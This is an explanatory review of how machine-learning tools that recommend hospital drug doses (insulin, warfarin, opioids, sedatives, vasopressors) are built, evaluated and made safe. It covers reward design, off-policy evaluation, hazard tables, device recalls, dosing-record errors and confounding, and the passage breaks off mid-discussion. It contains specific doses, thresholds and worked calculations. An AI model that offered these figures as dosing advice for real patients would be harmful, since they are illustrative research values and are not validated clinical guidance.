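# Safety and fairness checks for machine-learning tools that recommend medication doses in hospitals

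## How dosing tools learn, and why a good score is not enough

A dosing recommender is software that suggests a drug dose for a particular patient. It learns from data, usually hospital records of the doses clinicians gave, the blood tests and vital signs around them, and what happened to the patients afterwards. Researchers have built such tools for insulin, warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots), opioids, sedatives, and the drugs that raise blood pressure in intensive care. Usually, a clinician sees the suggested dose and decides what the patient gets.

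A standard dose works badly for these drugs. Many have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning a small gap between a dose that does too little and one that does harm. Too little warfarin raises the risk of a clot, and too much can cause a serious bleed. Clinicians adjust the dose using a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly the blood clots. According to *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (2025), a systematic review, traditional dosing gets only 55–65% of patients into the target range.

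Patients also differ widely in the dose they need. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, a review of the genetics, attributes roughly half of the variation in warfarin dose to variants in two genes together with known non-genetic factors. The other half is still unexplained. The right dose for a given patient can change too. Heart surgery sets off a stress response that raises blood glucose even in people without diabetes, and a patient's need for insulin can change within hours. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which only 15% of patients had their glucose properly controlled, between 70 and 180 mg/dL, on the first day after the operation.

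### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind of dosing tool predicts a maintenance dose, the steady dose a patient will eventually settle on. Warfarin is the standard example. In the method described in *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, researchers test which characteristics of treated patients go with a higher or lower maintenance dose, then fit a linear regression to the ones that matter. Newer versions replace the regression with machine learning. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (2026) compared nine model designs on records from an international warfarin consortium. On the larger of its two cohorts, 6,037 patients, the main model missed the true dose by 8.55 mg a week on average, and 46.6% of its predictions fell within 20% of the true dose. That beats earlier rigorous work. Many published figures look far better, which the paper explains by reporting that studies in this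 field show higher accuracy when their testing is less rigorous.

Pharmacokinetic models take a different route. They describe how the body distributes and clears a drug, and they correct themselves when a patient's blood level comes back from the laboratory. Take vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The software starts from the clearance typical of past patients with similar weight and kidney function, $CL_{typ}$, and after a blood test looks for the clearance $CL$ that minimises

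$$\frac{(\ln CL-\ln CL_{typ})^2}{\omega^2}+\frac{(C_{measured}-C_{predicted}(CL))^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ stands for how much patients differ from one another and $\sigma^2$ for the error in measuring and modelling the blood level. Daily exposure is the daily dose divided by clearance. With a clearance of 4 litres an hour, 2,000 mg a day gives an exposure of 500 mg·h/L, in the middle of the commonly used target of 400 to 600. Suppose the blood level is higher than expected and the estimate drops to 2.5 litres an hour. The same dose would now give 800, and 1,250 mg would bring it back to 500. Machine learning can handle more patient characteristics at once, and more tangled relationships between them, as *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (2026) points out. The pharmacokinetic model has the advantage of a physiological structure, which gives some basis for predicting doses the patient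 has not yet had.

Offline reinforcement learning suits repeated decisions, such as setting an insulin rate every hour. Without experimenting on patients, an algorithm uses past records to search for a policy, which is a rule for choosing a dose based on the patient's condition. Desman and colleagues built one, called GLUCOSE, for the first day after heart surgery. The example below follows one of its recommendations.

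Causal dose-response models try to predict what would happen to one patient at each of several doses, including doses the patient never received. *Causal Machine Learning for Patient-Level Intraoperative Opioid Dose Prediction* (Andersen, Karlsen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, OPIAID, designed using Danish records of 895,000 surgeries to recommend the opioid dose at the end of an operation. One model predicts pain at each dose and another predicts side effects. The tool then picks the dose with the lowest weighted sum of the two.

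The same predictions can lead to different recommended doses, depending on the weights. Suppose the predicted pain scores at 4, 6 and 8 mg are 6, 4 and 3, and the side-effect scores are 1, 2 and 4. Equal weights favour 6 mg. Tripling the weight on side effects moves the choice to 4 mg, and tripling the weight on pain moves it to 8 mg. Andersen and colleagues state their assumptions: the recorded outcome resulted from the recorded dose, no unrecorded factor influenced both, and every type of patient had some chance of receiving every dose. Their paper describes the design and a plan to test it on 700 surgical patients, but has no results yet. Lim (2026), in *Stratified Causal Inference for Intensive Care Unit Risk Prediction*, applied the same general idea to pairs of fentanyl and propofol doses.

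Language models have a supporting role in these tools. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to extract 40 kinds of symptom from doctors' notes, while a separate policy chose the insulin dose. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) thinks language interfaces may make this sort of optimisation available to more people, but treats them as an extra layer whose recommendations need their own validation. A chatbot that discusses insulin doses fluently must still pass all the tests required of a dosing recommender.

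### One insulin recommendation, from record to patient

Picture a patient a few hours out of bypass surgery, with a glucose reading of 142 mg/dL.

The *state* is the information the software has at that hour. For GLUCOSE, this is more than 70 items, including vital signs, laboratory values, ventilator status and the doses of blood-pressure drugs. It also includes the previous four hours of glucose readings and how much glucose changed for each unit of insulin.

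The *action* is the hourly insulin dose, rounded to a whole unit. Desman and colleagues capped it at 10 units, partly to guard against low glucose and partly because only 2.29% of recorded doses were higher.

The *reward* is the number the system learns to maximise, standing in for a good outcome. Desman and colleagues set it at 0.2, its highest value, for glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Below 140 it falls in a straight line to −1 at 70. Above 180 it falls faster, to −1 at 220, and it never goes lower than that. For a glucose level of $x$, this comes to

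$$r(x)=0.2-1.2\,\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{140-x}{70},\ \frac{x-180}{40}\right)\right)$$

with a further deduction of 0.001 times the square of the dose, so that 10 units cost 0.1.

The *policy* comes out of all this by estimation. For each state and dose, the algorithm estimates the total reward likely to follow, counting each hour at 0.67 of the hour before:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_1+0.67\,r_2+0.67^2\,r_3+\dots]$$

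Rewards more than about three hours away have little effect on a dose's estimated value. Training steers the policy toward the dose with the highest estimate. Because the records contain few examples of unusual doses, the method (conservative Q-learning) deliberately lowers the estimates for doses that clinicians seldom gave to similar patients.

Desman and colleagues looked at the tenth of cases where GLUCOSE, an insulin-dosing tool, and the treating clinicians disagreed most. Mean glucose in that group was 142 mg/dL. The clinicians had given 5.9 units of insulin on average, and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The clinicians may have been giving too much, or they may have known something about those patients that wasn't in the record. The patients got the larger dose, so nobody observed what the smaller one would have done.

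GLUCOSE has only run on past records, so the example for the rest of the path is a tool that Wang and colleagues built for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. It sits inside the hospital's insulin-ordering screen, reads the record in real time, and displays a regimen, which the clinician can adopt or override by giving something else. In their 16-patient trial, physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Whether the clinician adopts or overrides the regimen, the patient receives a dose, and the next glucose reading becomes part of the next state. The software and the clinician therefore determine the dose together, and Zhao argues that an evaluation has to cover that joint policy. Evaluators also need to interpret the dosing record carefully, because an order in the system does not prove that anyone gave the drug.

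### Copying clinicians and finding a better dose

Developers can train a model to predict the dose clinicians gave or to recommend the dose that would work best. These two kinds of model are easy to confuse because both produce a dose and both can have a small error.

Wang and colleagues trained their policy on both aims at once. The training objective penalises doses that stray from the clinician's choice, which keeps the policy within a sensible range, and rewards good predicted glucose. On the internal test set, the policy's doses differed by an average of 1.10 units from those clinicians had actually given, so this figure measures imitation. In a later comparison, the error was 1.18 units, measured against doses recommended by a panel of three specialists, which puts the tool between intermediate physicians (1.27) and senior ones (0.95). Neither figure measures what the patients' glucose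 would have done on the tool's doses.

How well a recorded dose serves as the right answer for a tool to learn from depends on the drug. Warfarin is a fairly easy case because clinicians adjust the dose until the INR settles, so the maintenance dose in the record is one that worked, at least by the blood test. A recorded hourly insulin dose is just what somebody gave, and it may not have worked. For opioids, the record contains no right answer at all, so Andersen and colleagues construct one afterwards by rule, for instance by adding 2 mg of morphine equivalent if the patient had moderate pain in the first hour.

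A model that does more than imitate past doses faces a harder problem, confounding by indication. Sicker patients get different doses because they are sicker, and a naive model will attribute effects of the illness to the dose. Average error also ignores whether a dose was too high or too low. Three units too much insulin counts the same as three units too little, though too much risks dangerously low glucose and too little risks a few hours of high glucose. The signed dose error, the recommended dose minus the dose that proved right, distinguishes the two.

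### From a good score to evidence of better care

Policies are usually scored differently, by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what clinicians did to estimate how the new policy would have performed. GLUCOSE scored 0.0 on the internal test patients against −1.29 for the clinicians, and −0.63 against −1.02 on patients from other hospitals. These scores are sums of the reward above, not counts of infections, deaths or even hours in range. Desman and colleagues also trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on the internal test set, which inflates the internal score. The external result is more believable, and it shows a lead of 0.39 rather than 1.29.

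Warfarin models have also shown this kind of shrinkage. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* describes four models for predicting the dose at discharge that all beat physicians in internal validation, but not on outside data. It can also be hard to find out which data a tool was tested on. The same review reports that 84.0% of INR predictions were accurate for a system trained on 19,719 hospital patients, against 81.9% for expert physicians, and that nobody validated the system externally. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* gives the same two percentages but attributes them to an external hospital's data.

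Very few teams have gone on to test their policies on people. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026:

| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Prospective trial in humans | 3 |
| Simulated environment | 2 |
| Past records only | 45 |

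Of the three human trials, only the one by Wang and colleagues tested drug dosing. The other two tested brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. The shortage of drug trials matters because retrospective scores can be far too optimistic, as Frost and colleagues found in a simulation. Warfarin research is only slightly more advanced. Of the 14 studies in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, three reported any safety outcome, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

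Zhao's answer is an "evidence ladder" of six rungs. It gives a workable order for the checks on a dosing recommender:

| Rung | Question | What a dosing team would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem as posed match the clinical one? | Clinicians' review of the purpose; reasons for the chosen state, doses and reward |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Enough similar patients who had similar doses; audits of confounding, missing data and timing |
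| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty, against simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results by patient group; tests under altered assumptions and shifted practice |
| Prospective study | Does the tool help in real work? | Silent trials, then controlled use |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, a response to drift, repeat audits |

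Zhao proposed the ladder for reinforcement learning in a narrative review, but most of its questions apply equally well to a warfarin regression. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and cannot replace them. For example, Desman and colleagues defined good control for GLUCOSE as 70–180 mg/dL, but their reward formula gives a glucose of 100 a score of −0.49, about the same as a glucose of 203, which they class as too high. This may be reasonable, since a patient at 100 is closer to a dangerous low and guidelines for critically ill patients aim for 140–180. But it is a clinical judgement that off-policy evaluation cannot check, because the evaluation adds up the same reward.

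## Setting the tool's purpose, dose limits and known hazards

Developers need to decide which outcomes the tool should favor before they train it, because the choice of records, the reward and the dose limits all depend on that decision. For example, whether a glucose of 100 mg/dL should score worse than 150 depends on who the patients are and how often nurses check them. Developers also need to work out how the tool could hurt someone.

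### Writing the intended-use statement

An intended-use statement covers the drug, the patients, the setting, the user, the timing, and whether the tool advises or acts. The statement for Glucommander, an existing insulin-dosing program, is a useful example. Glucommander calculates doses by fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the statement for a machine-learning tool must cover the same points. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, Glucommander recommends intravenous or injected insulin for patients aged two and over, aiming for a glucose range that a physician sets. Trained staff may accept, change or ignore each dose, and they give all the insulin themselves. The exclusions include people with an insulin allergy and patients expected to live less than 48 hours.

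The FDA's decision summary of the same title for EndoTool Cloud, another insulin tool, adds a minimum weight of 12 kg. It also warns that starting insulin in a patient whose potassium is already low can cause a life-threatening drop, so clinicians should check the potassium level first. Neither statement sets a maximum age for the glucose reading, which a tool that recommends a new dose every hour needs.

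For a tool like GLUCOSE, the statement might read as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

> The tool recommends an intravenous insulin rate of 0 to 10 units an hour for adults in the first 24 hours after heart surgery, in intensive care units that measure glucose at least hourly. Nurses and doctors trained to use the tool see a recommendation only when there is a glucose result less than 15 minutes old. A clinician confirms every dose, and the tool does not control the pump. The tool makes no recommendation for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (an emergency with its own insulin protocol) or for patients already receiving more than 10 units an hour.

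Engineers can test each part of that statement. For instance, the recommendations should stop at hour 25. A ward that measures glucose every four hours falls outside the statement, so using the tool there would require new evidence.

A tool that only recommends doses can still strongly influence what patients receive. Physicians adopted most of the recommendations in Wang and colleagues' trial, so a bad recommendation would often have led to a bad dose. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) propose that doctors in early studies write down a dose before seeing the software's recommendation, then choose the final dose. This takes longer, but it lets researchers measure how much the software changed the doctor's choice.

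### How dosing software has failed

Most of the documented failures had little to do with how the software chose a dose. A machine-learning tool would be prone to the same failures because it depends on the same meters, screens and updates.

In July 2026 Nova Biomedical began correcting a hospital glucose meter that could file a result under the wrong patient. When a nurse scanned a new patient's barcode, the previous patient's details could stay on the screen, and if the nurse accepted them, the result went to the previous patient's record. The company's notice on the FDA website, *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026), lists inappropriate insulin among the possible consequences. Newsroom America's *FDA: Stop Using Affected Nova StatStrip Gen 2.0 Glucose Meters* (2026) reports that by the end of October the FDA had put the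 fault in its most serious recall class and told hospitals that had another meter to stop using the affected model until an update arrived. A dosing recommender that reads the record would have trouble detecting the error, since a glucose of 240 is plausible for either patient.

Units cause trouble too. Pharmacy Times' *Roche's Insulin Dosing App Receives FDA Recall Due to Bug* describes a dose calculator in which the unit of measurement could change. Luo (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record*, found unit mismatches and unsafe doses when language models recommended treatment in a diabetes simulation. Some laboratories report glucose in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, and the two differ by a factor of 18. If software reads 10 mmol/L as 10 mg/dL, a patient at 180 mg/dL appears to be close to death from low glucose. A simple range check catches that.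 The same check could easily miss a weight of 176 pounds recorded as 176 kg, which makes a weight-based vasopressor dose 2.2 times too high. (Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.)

Other errors come from old or missing readings. An earlier version of EndoTool did not always sound an alert when a glucose measurement was due, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EndoTool Drug Dose Calculator* (2010). MedTech Dive reported that the controller for Omnipod Dash, a home insulin pump, occasionally based its advice on a reading more than 10 minutes old. The manufacturer had received 11 complaints and knew of no injuries.

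The Omnipod 5 Android app dropped the decimal point if a user typed a dose without a leading zero. Typing ".2" produced 2 units, and ".20" could produce 20. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* reports two injuries and a possible overdose of 10 to 100 times the intended amount.

The 2019 recall of EndoTool IV is the closest match to a hospital dosing recommender. The software's insulin calculations were "erroneously high", and the FDA attributed the fault to software change control, the company's process for managing changes to its code. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Monarch Medical Technologies EndoTool IV* (2019), the company responded by emailing customers a briefing and a tip card reminding staff to use clinical judgement. This is a weak safeguard because, although a nurse will probably notice a tenfold overdose, a dose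 20% too high looks like any other dose.

### Building the hazard table

Jia and colleagues used a method called SHARD to find hazards in a vasopressor tool. They drew the workflow and, for each step, asked what would happen if someone left it out, did it when it wasn't needed, did it early or late, or did it incorrectly. They found six hazards, including a delayed dose, the wrong drug and a sudden change in dose. They traced the sudden change to 19 possible causes, only five of which concerned the model's design or training. The others included a kinked line, a pump failure, another patient's test results, values in the wrong unit, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

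The team had two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant, but no nurse. Jia and colleagues point out that nurses usually make the dose adjustments at the bedside, so a hospital repeating the exercise should include a nurse.

A short table for an insulin or vasopressor tool might look like this:

| Cause | Harm | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose result filed under the wrong patient | Insulin for someone who doesn't need it; severe low glucose | Match wristband, meter and record; request a repeat after an implausible jump | Scan a second patient while the first is still on screen |
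| Wrong unit for glucose or weight | Dose wrong by a fixed factor | Store the unit with every number; reject values without one | Send the same patient in both units; the doses must match |
| Glucose reading too old | Insulin for a level that has already fallen | Withdraw the recommendation when the reading expires; sound an alert | Cut the data feed and time the response |
| Decimal point lost on entry | Overdose of 10 times or more | Display the dose again before confirmation; apply a dose cap | Enter .2, 0.2 and .20 |
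| Software update alters the calculation | Doses slightly too high for everyone | Compare old and new versions before release; keep the old one ready | Run both versions on a fixed set of patients |
| Model recommends a sharp change in vasopressor | Sudden low or high blood pressure; abnormal heart rhythm | Limit the change per step | Replay whole stays and record the largest jump in each |

The team then rates each row for severity and likelihood, using numbers where available and judgement otherwise, and addresses the worst hazards first. It should review the table again whenever the software is updated, because a change can easily seem smaller than it is. For example, the FDA summary for EndoTool Cloud lists changes to the dosing calculations, yet gives an unchanged "core insulin dosing algorithm" as one reason for not requiring a clinical study.

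### Turning the table into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some sectors, including England's health service, require one. The intended-use statement sets the scope of the argument, and each row of the hazard table becomes a claim the team must support.

In the first row, the claim is that one patient's glucose result will not produce a dose for another. The reasons are the identity match and the repeat test. The evidence is a record of someone trying and failing to cause the error on the hospital's own meters. If nobody has tried this, readers can see from the row that the claim has no evidence.

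Jia and colleagues built part of such a case. Its top-level claim is that the risk from giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. They developed the argument down to specific evidence for one hazard, the sudden change in vasopressor dose, and marked the others as still to be developed.

Their example also shows why a team should set its pass mark in advance. They required sudden dose changes to be "close to clinician practice" but set no numerical limit. In the test records, clinicians made a jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute for 3% of patients. The first model recommended such a jump for 35%, and a modified model did so for 8%. Jia and colleagues accepted 8% as meeting the requirement, though it is nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

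### Testing the AI Clinician for dangerous doses

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning tool that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Its claimed survival benefit is estimated from past records. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined how often the tool chooses a dose that experts consider plainly dangerous. With clinicians' help, they defined four dangerous decisions, two mainly about giving too little treatment and two about giving too much, and looked for them in 984,269 data points from a US intensive-care database.

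| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose, over 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Blood pressure 55 or below and central venous pressure 5 or below, suggesting too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
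| Blood pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians in three of the four situations. In the third row of the table, the difference was not significant. (The statistical test treats the data points as independent, although many come from the same patient, so it probably overstates the certainty.)

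Festor and colleagues then changed the model's reward, which had originally favoured survival at 90 days and penalised death. They added a 30-point penalty for every unsafe decision in the training records and retrained the model. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

Clinicians made 21,489 decisions that the retrained tool's developers defined as unsafe, or 2.2% of the data points. The original tool made 20,079 such decisions, and the retrained tool still made 18,929, or 1.9%. Festor and colleagues report a 12% reduction relative to clinicians, but the reduction relative to the original tool is about 6%.

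A likely reason is the way the tool groups patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states, reassigns them every four hours, and suggests doses based on their state. Patients in the same state can have different blood pressures. If only a few have pressures above 95, the penalties from those patients may not outweigh the expected benefit to the rest of the group.

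The definitions are also debatable. They class more than half of recorded decisions at a blood pressure below 55 as unsafe, so some of those decisions were probably reasonable. Festor and colleagues found that the patients left untreated tended to be less ill, and some may have been at the end of life. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need their blood pressure kept high. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges a similar objection, that sepsis has no ground truth for a safe dose. An independent panel of intensive-care doctors validated its scenarios. Festor and colleagues did not check whether patients who received the "unsafe" doses did worse.

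### What happens when the reward leaves something out

Penalties for particular doses can't repair a reward that omits an outcome patients care about. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, looked at one such omission. Using records of 47,144 intensive-care stays, they trained two policies to recommend hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. The reward for hour $t$ of stay $i$ is

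$$r_t^i=-w_p\cdot\frac{1}{T_i}\cdot\frac{p_t^i}{p_{max}}-w_m\cdot\mathbb{1}[t=T_i-1]\cdot m^i$$

where $p_t^i$ is the patient's pain score, $p_{max}$ the highest possible score and $T_i$ the length of the stay in hours. The value of $m^i$ is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T_i-1]$ makes the death penalty apply only in the last hour. One policy had $w_m=0$, so it counted only pain. The joint policy, covering pain and death, had $w_m=10\,w_p$.

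That ratio is a moral and clinical judgement. If $w_p=1$, the penalty is 1 for a whole stay in the worst pain and 10 for a death, so the formula treats the pain as equivalent to a 10% risk of death. But the training method discounts the future, counting each hour at 0.99 of the hour before. Calculated from the start of a ten-day stay, the penalty is $10\times0.99^{239}\approx0.9$ for a death in the final hour and about 0.38 for ten days of the worst pain, which makes the pain equivalent to a 42% risk of death. A clinician asked to approve the two weights would not know this, so developers should show reviewers worked trade-offs along with the formula.

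No patient had received either policy's doses on purpose, so Romero-Hernández and Camara measured how closely the clinicians' doses happened to match them. For each stay in a held-out fifth of the data, the agreement score was

$$C_i=1-\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{|\text{clinician's dose}-\text{policy's dose}|}{\text{largest recorded dose of that drug}}\right)$$

averaged over drugs and hours. Agreement with either policy went with less pain. Agreement with the pain-only policy also went with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while agreement with the joint policy went with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy raised opioid doses and restricted propofol, a sedative. The joint policy lowered opioids and relied more on propofol.

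These correlations don't show that the joint policy would save lives, because confounding by indication could produce them even if the doses made no difference. Suppose 1,000 mildly ill patients have a 5% risk of death and 1,000 severely ill patients have a 30% risk, whatever dose they get. Clinicians give a low opioid dose to 80% of the mildly ill and 20% of the severely ill, and a high dose to the rest. Then 10% of the patients on the low dose die, against 25% of those on the high dose. A policy that always recommends the low dose would match the care of survivors more often than the care of patients who died, even though following it would not change anyone's risk of death.

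Training can build this pattern into the policy. A reward that penalises death favours doses that survivors received, and survivors were often less ill to begin with. This explanation fits the study's finding that the pain-only policy reinforced dosing patterns typical of patients with more illnesses, while the joint policy moved away from them. Romero-Hernández and Camara say their results are preliminary and capture associations, not causation. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a pain-only reward, because such a reward would not stop a policy from relieving pain in ways that reduce survival.

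### Penalties, caps, change limits and refusals

A penalty during training makes a model less likely to recommend a dangerous dose but does not forbid it, and it covers only the dangers its designers defined. Jia and colleagues penalised vasopressor changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Their model chose among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is almost a twentyfold increase, but the difference is only 0.746, so the change is neither penalised nor counted as a dangerous jump.

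With a hard cap, software checks the dose after the model has chosen it and blocks anything over the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) compared penalties with a broader filter of this type, which checks each decision against clinical guidelines. A policy trained with penalties broke the rules 22.88% of the time, compared with 0.41% with the filter. The test ran in a simulation, and *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), the paper that introduced it, warns against using it to draw conclusions about real patients. Still, the gap is large and easy to explain, since the filter is designed to block decisions that break the rules.

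The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. This in effect makes the filtered tool a different policy, so developers need to evaluate it with the filter on. A cap also doesn't stop a dose that is under the limit but wrong for the patient. Five units of insulin an hour is within GLUCOSE's 10-unit cap but could be dangerous at a glucose of 75. Caps on high doses can't prevent undertreatment either, and they can cause it in the few patients who need more than the limit.

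Limiting the change from one dose to the next prevents sudden jumps, but the right limit depends on the drug and the direction of the change. If glucose drops to 60 mg/dL, insulin should stop at once, so an insulin tool should limit only increases. A rapid decrease in vasopressors can cause a collapse in blood pressure, so a vasopressor tool has to limit both increases and decreases. The limit on increases slows the response in an emergency. At 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute per step, going from zero to 0.5 takes five steps, and with the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks the fifth would come 16 hours after the first. Small steps can also add up to a bad dose even if each one is within the limit.

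The last option is for the tool to withhold a dose recommendation. If a patient's insulin exceeds 500 units an hour, Glucommander displays a warning instructing staff to contact the treating provider before resuming. That threshold is for extreme insulin resistance and would not stop an error that turned 5 units into 50. Glucommander has other safety limits, but the FDA summary does not give their values. Withholding a recommendation depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. It also returns the decision to the clinician, often for the most difficult patients, so the ward needs a standard protocol ready.

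Training penalties, dose caps, limits on dose changes and rules for withholding a recommendation can all fail at once. Suppose a patient has a glucose of 95 mg/dL and is receiving 5 units of insulin an hour. The meter records another patient's reading of 260 in this patient's chart, and the tool recommends 8 units an hour. Training penalties don't discourage that dose because it is reasonable for a glucose of 260. It is also below a cap of 10 units an hour and within a change limit of 4, and a reading of 260 doesn't trigger the rule for withholding a recommendation. Preventing this error requires a check that the blood tested came from the right patient.

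## Checking whether hospital records can support the recommended doses

A dosing recommender has to estimate what would have happened to past patients on doses that most of them never received. Whether hospital records can support such an estimate depends on how clinicians chose the doses and how staff recorded them. A developer can learn a lot about both before training a model.

### Finding out what dose the patient received

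Hospital databases often hold more than one version of a dose. The order is what a clinician asked for, and the administration record is what a nurse documented giving. If a drug runs continuously through a pump, the pump may also keep a log. These records can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, a doctor orders 6 units of insulin an hour, but the patient's glucose starts to drop quickly and the nurse turns the pump down to 4 before anyone updates the order.

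If patients often receive 4 units when the order says 6, a model trained on the orders will mistake the effect of 4 units for the effect of 6. It will then recommend 6 units for the next patient who needs that effect, which is 50% too much.

*Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often recorded doses matched those on infusion pumps. Over 18 visits, a researcher read the pumps of 27 ventilated children and compared the doses with the hospital's database. For the average patient, the orders matched the pump 30.8% of the time and the administration record matched it 31.4% of the time. The ventilator settings in the same database almost always matched.

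Wrong doses accounted for 97 of the 208 errors in the orders, but only 24 of the 199 in the administration record. In the other 175, the drug was either running with no record of it or recorded as running when it was not. This suggests that the administration record is more often incomplete than wrong about the dose.

The 31% figure is probably too pessimistic. Pham and colleagues counted only exact matches, and they compared each pump reading with the nearest entry, which could be up to 24 hours away, so a routine rate change in between could count as an error. The study was also small and came from one hospital. But the median error rate for norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, was 100% in both tables, which is a serious concern for anyone training a vasopressor tool.

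For each drug, a hospital can take a sample of patients, line up their orders, administration records and pump logs by time, and count how often they agree. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes a team that does this and treats the pump log as the correct record. The team can then tell whether a patient received an unintended dose or a nurse wrote down the wrong number. A hospital without pump logs can train the tool on administration records, but it should first compare a sample of them with the doses actually given at the bedside.

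### Missing measurements and missing patients

Clinicians order tests when they are worried about a patient, so a missing result often means that the patient seemed well. Replacing the missing result with an average makes a well patient look like a typical one.

Missing data in the reward is more harmful, because the reward defines success. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) examined the usual methods of offline reinforcement learning on a Korean stroke registry. Part of the standard reward was the change in a patient's stroke severity over the first 24 hours. About 80% of records lacked this figure, and the software set it to zero by default, so that part of the reward contained no information about how most patients had done.

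Developers should compare the doses, illness severity and outcomes of patients who have a given measurement with those of patients who don't. If outcomes are missing, they can also recalculate the result under different assumptions about them. Suppose 1,000 patients got a high dose and 1,000 a low dose, and a tenth of each group has no recorded outcome. Among the rest, 90 died on the high dose (10%) and 108 on the low dose (12%). Depending on the missing outcomes, true mortality could be anywhere from 9% to 19% on the high dose and from 10.8% to 20.8% on the low dose. Those are extreme limits, but the two-point difference is weak evidence for the high dose until the team knows why the outcomes are missing.

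### Why the patient got that dose

Sicker patients often get different doses, so it can be hard to rule out that the illness, rather than the dose, caused an outcome. This problem is called confounding by indication. For example, dialysis patients on higher doses of erythropoietin drugs, which treat anaemia, die more often. *Erythropoietin Dose and Mortality in Hemodialysis Patients* (Streja, Park and colleagues, 2016) describes the question of whether the drug is the cause as "still hotly debated". Clinicians raise the dose when the anaemia doesn't respond, and a poor response can itself be a sign of serious illness. The unadjusted data would show the same pattern whether the drug or the illness caused the deaths.

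If hospital records can't support the doses a model recommends, the model can withhold treatment from the patients who need it most. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that reinforcement learning on sepsis records was biased against intensive treatment.

The usual remedy is to compare patients who are alike in everything on record except the dose. One way is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of getting the dose they got. If 80% of severely ill patients received a high dose and 20% a low one, each low-dose patient counts as 5 people and each high-dose patient as 1.25. Both weighted groups then represent the same set of severely ill patients. Repeated doses complicate this because each insulin dose affects the next glucose reading, which in turn influences the next dose. Streja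 and colleagues used a marginal structural model, a method that can apply such weights at each decision over time.

Statistical methods cannot adjust for something that nobody recorded. The first check is therefore to ask the doctors and nurses who set the dose what makes them raise or lower it, then see whether the data include each reason, with a timestamp earlier than the dose. If nurses withhold sedatives because a patient looks grey and the database has no field for that, the patient's appearance is a confounder the team cannot adjust for.

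A second check is whether adjustment balanced the dose groups. For each characteristic, the team divides the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. By convention, a result below 0.1 counts as balanced.

Rhee's study offers a third check, which is useful for any tool that learns from a reward. The policy chose among combinations of drugs that prevent clots, not among doses, but the problem is the same. Using 44,894 patients, Rhee estimated that the policy outscored physicians by 0.0069. When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the lead grew to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability at three months from information that predated treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between prediction and result:

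$$r=-\frac{\text{actual disability}-\text{predicted disability}}{6}$$

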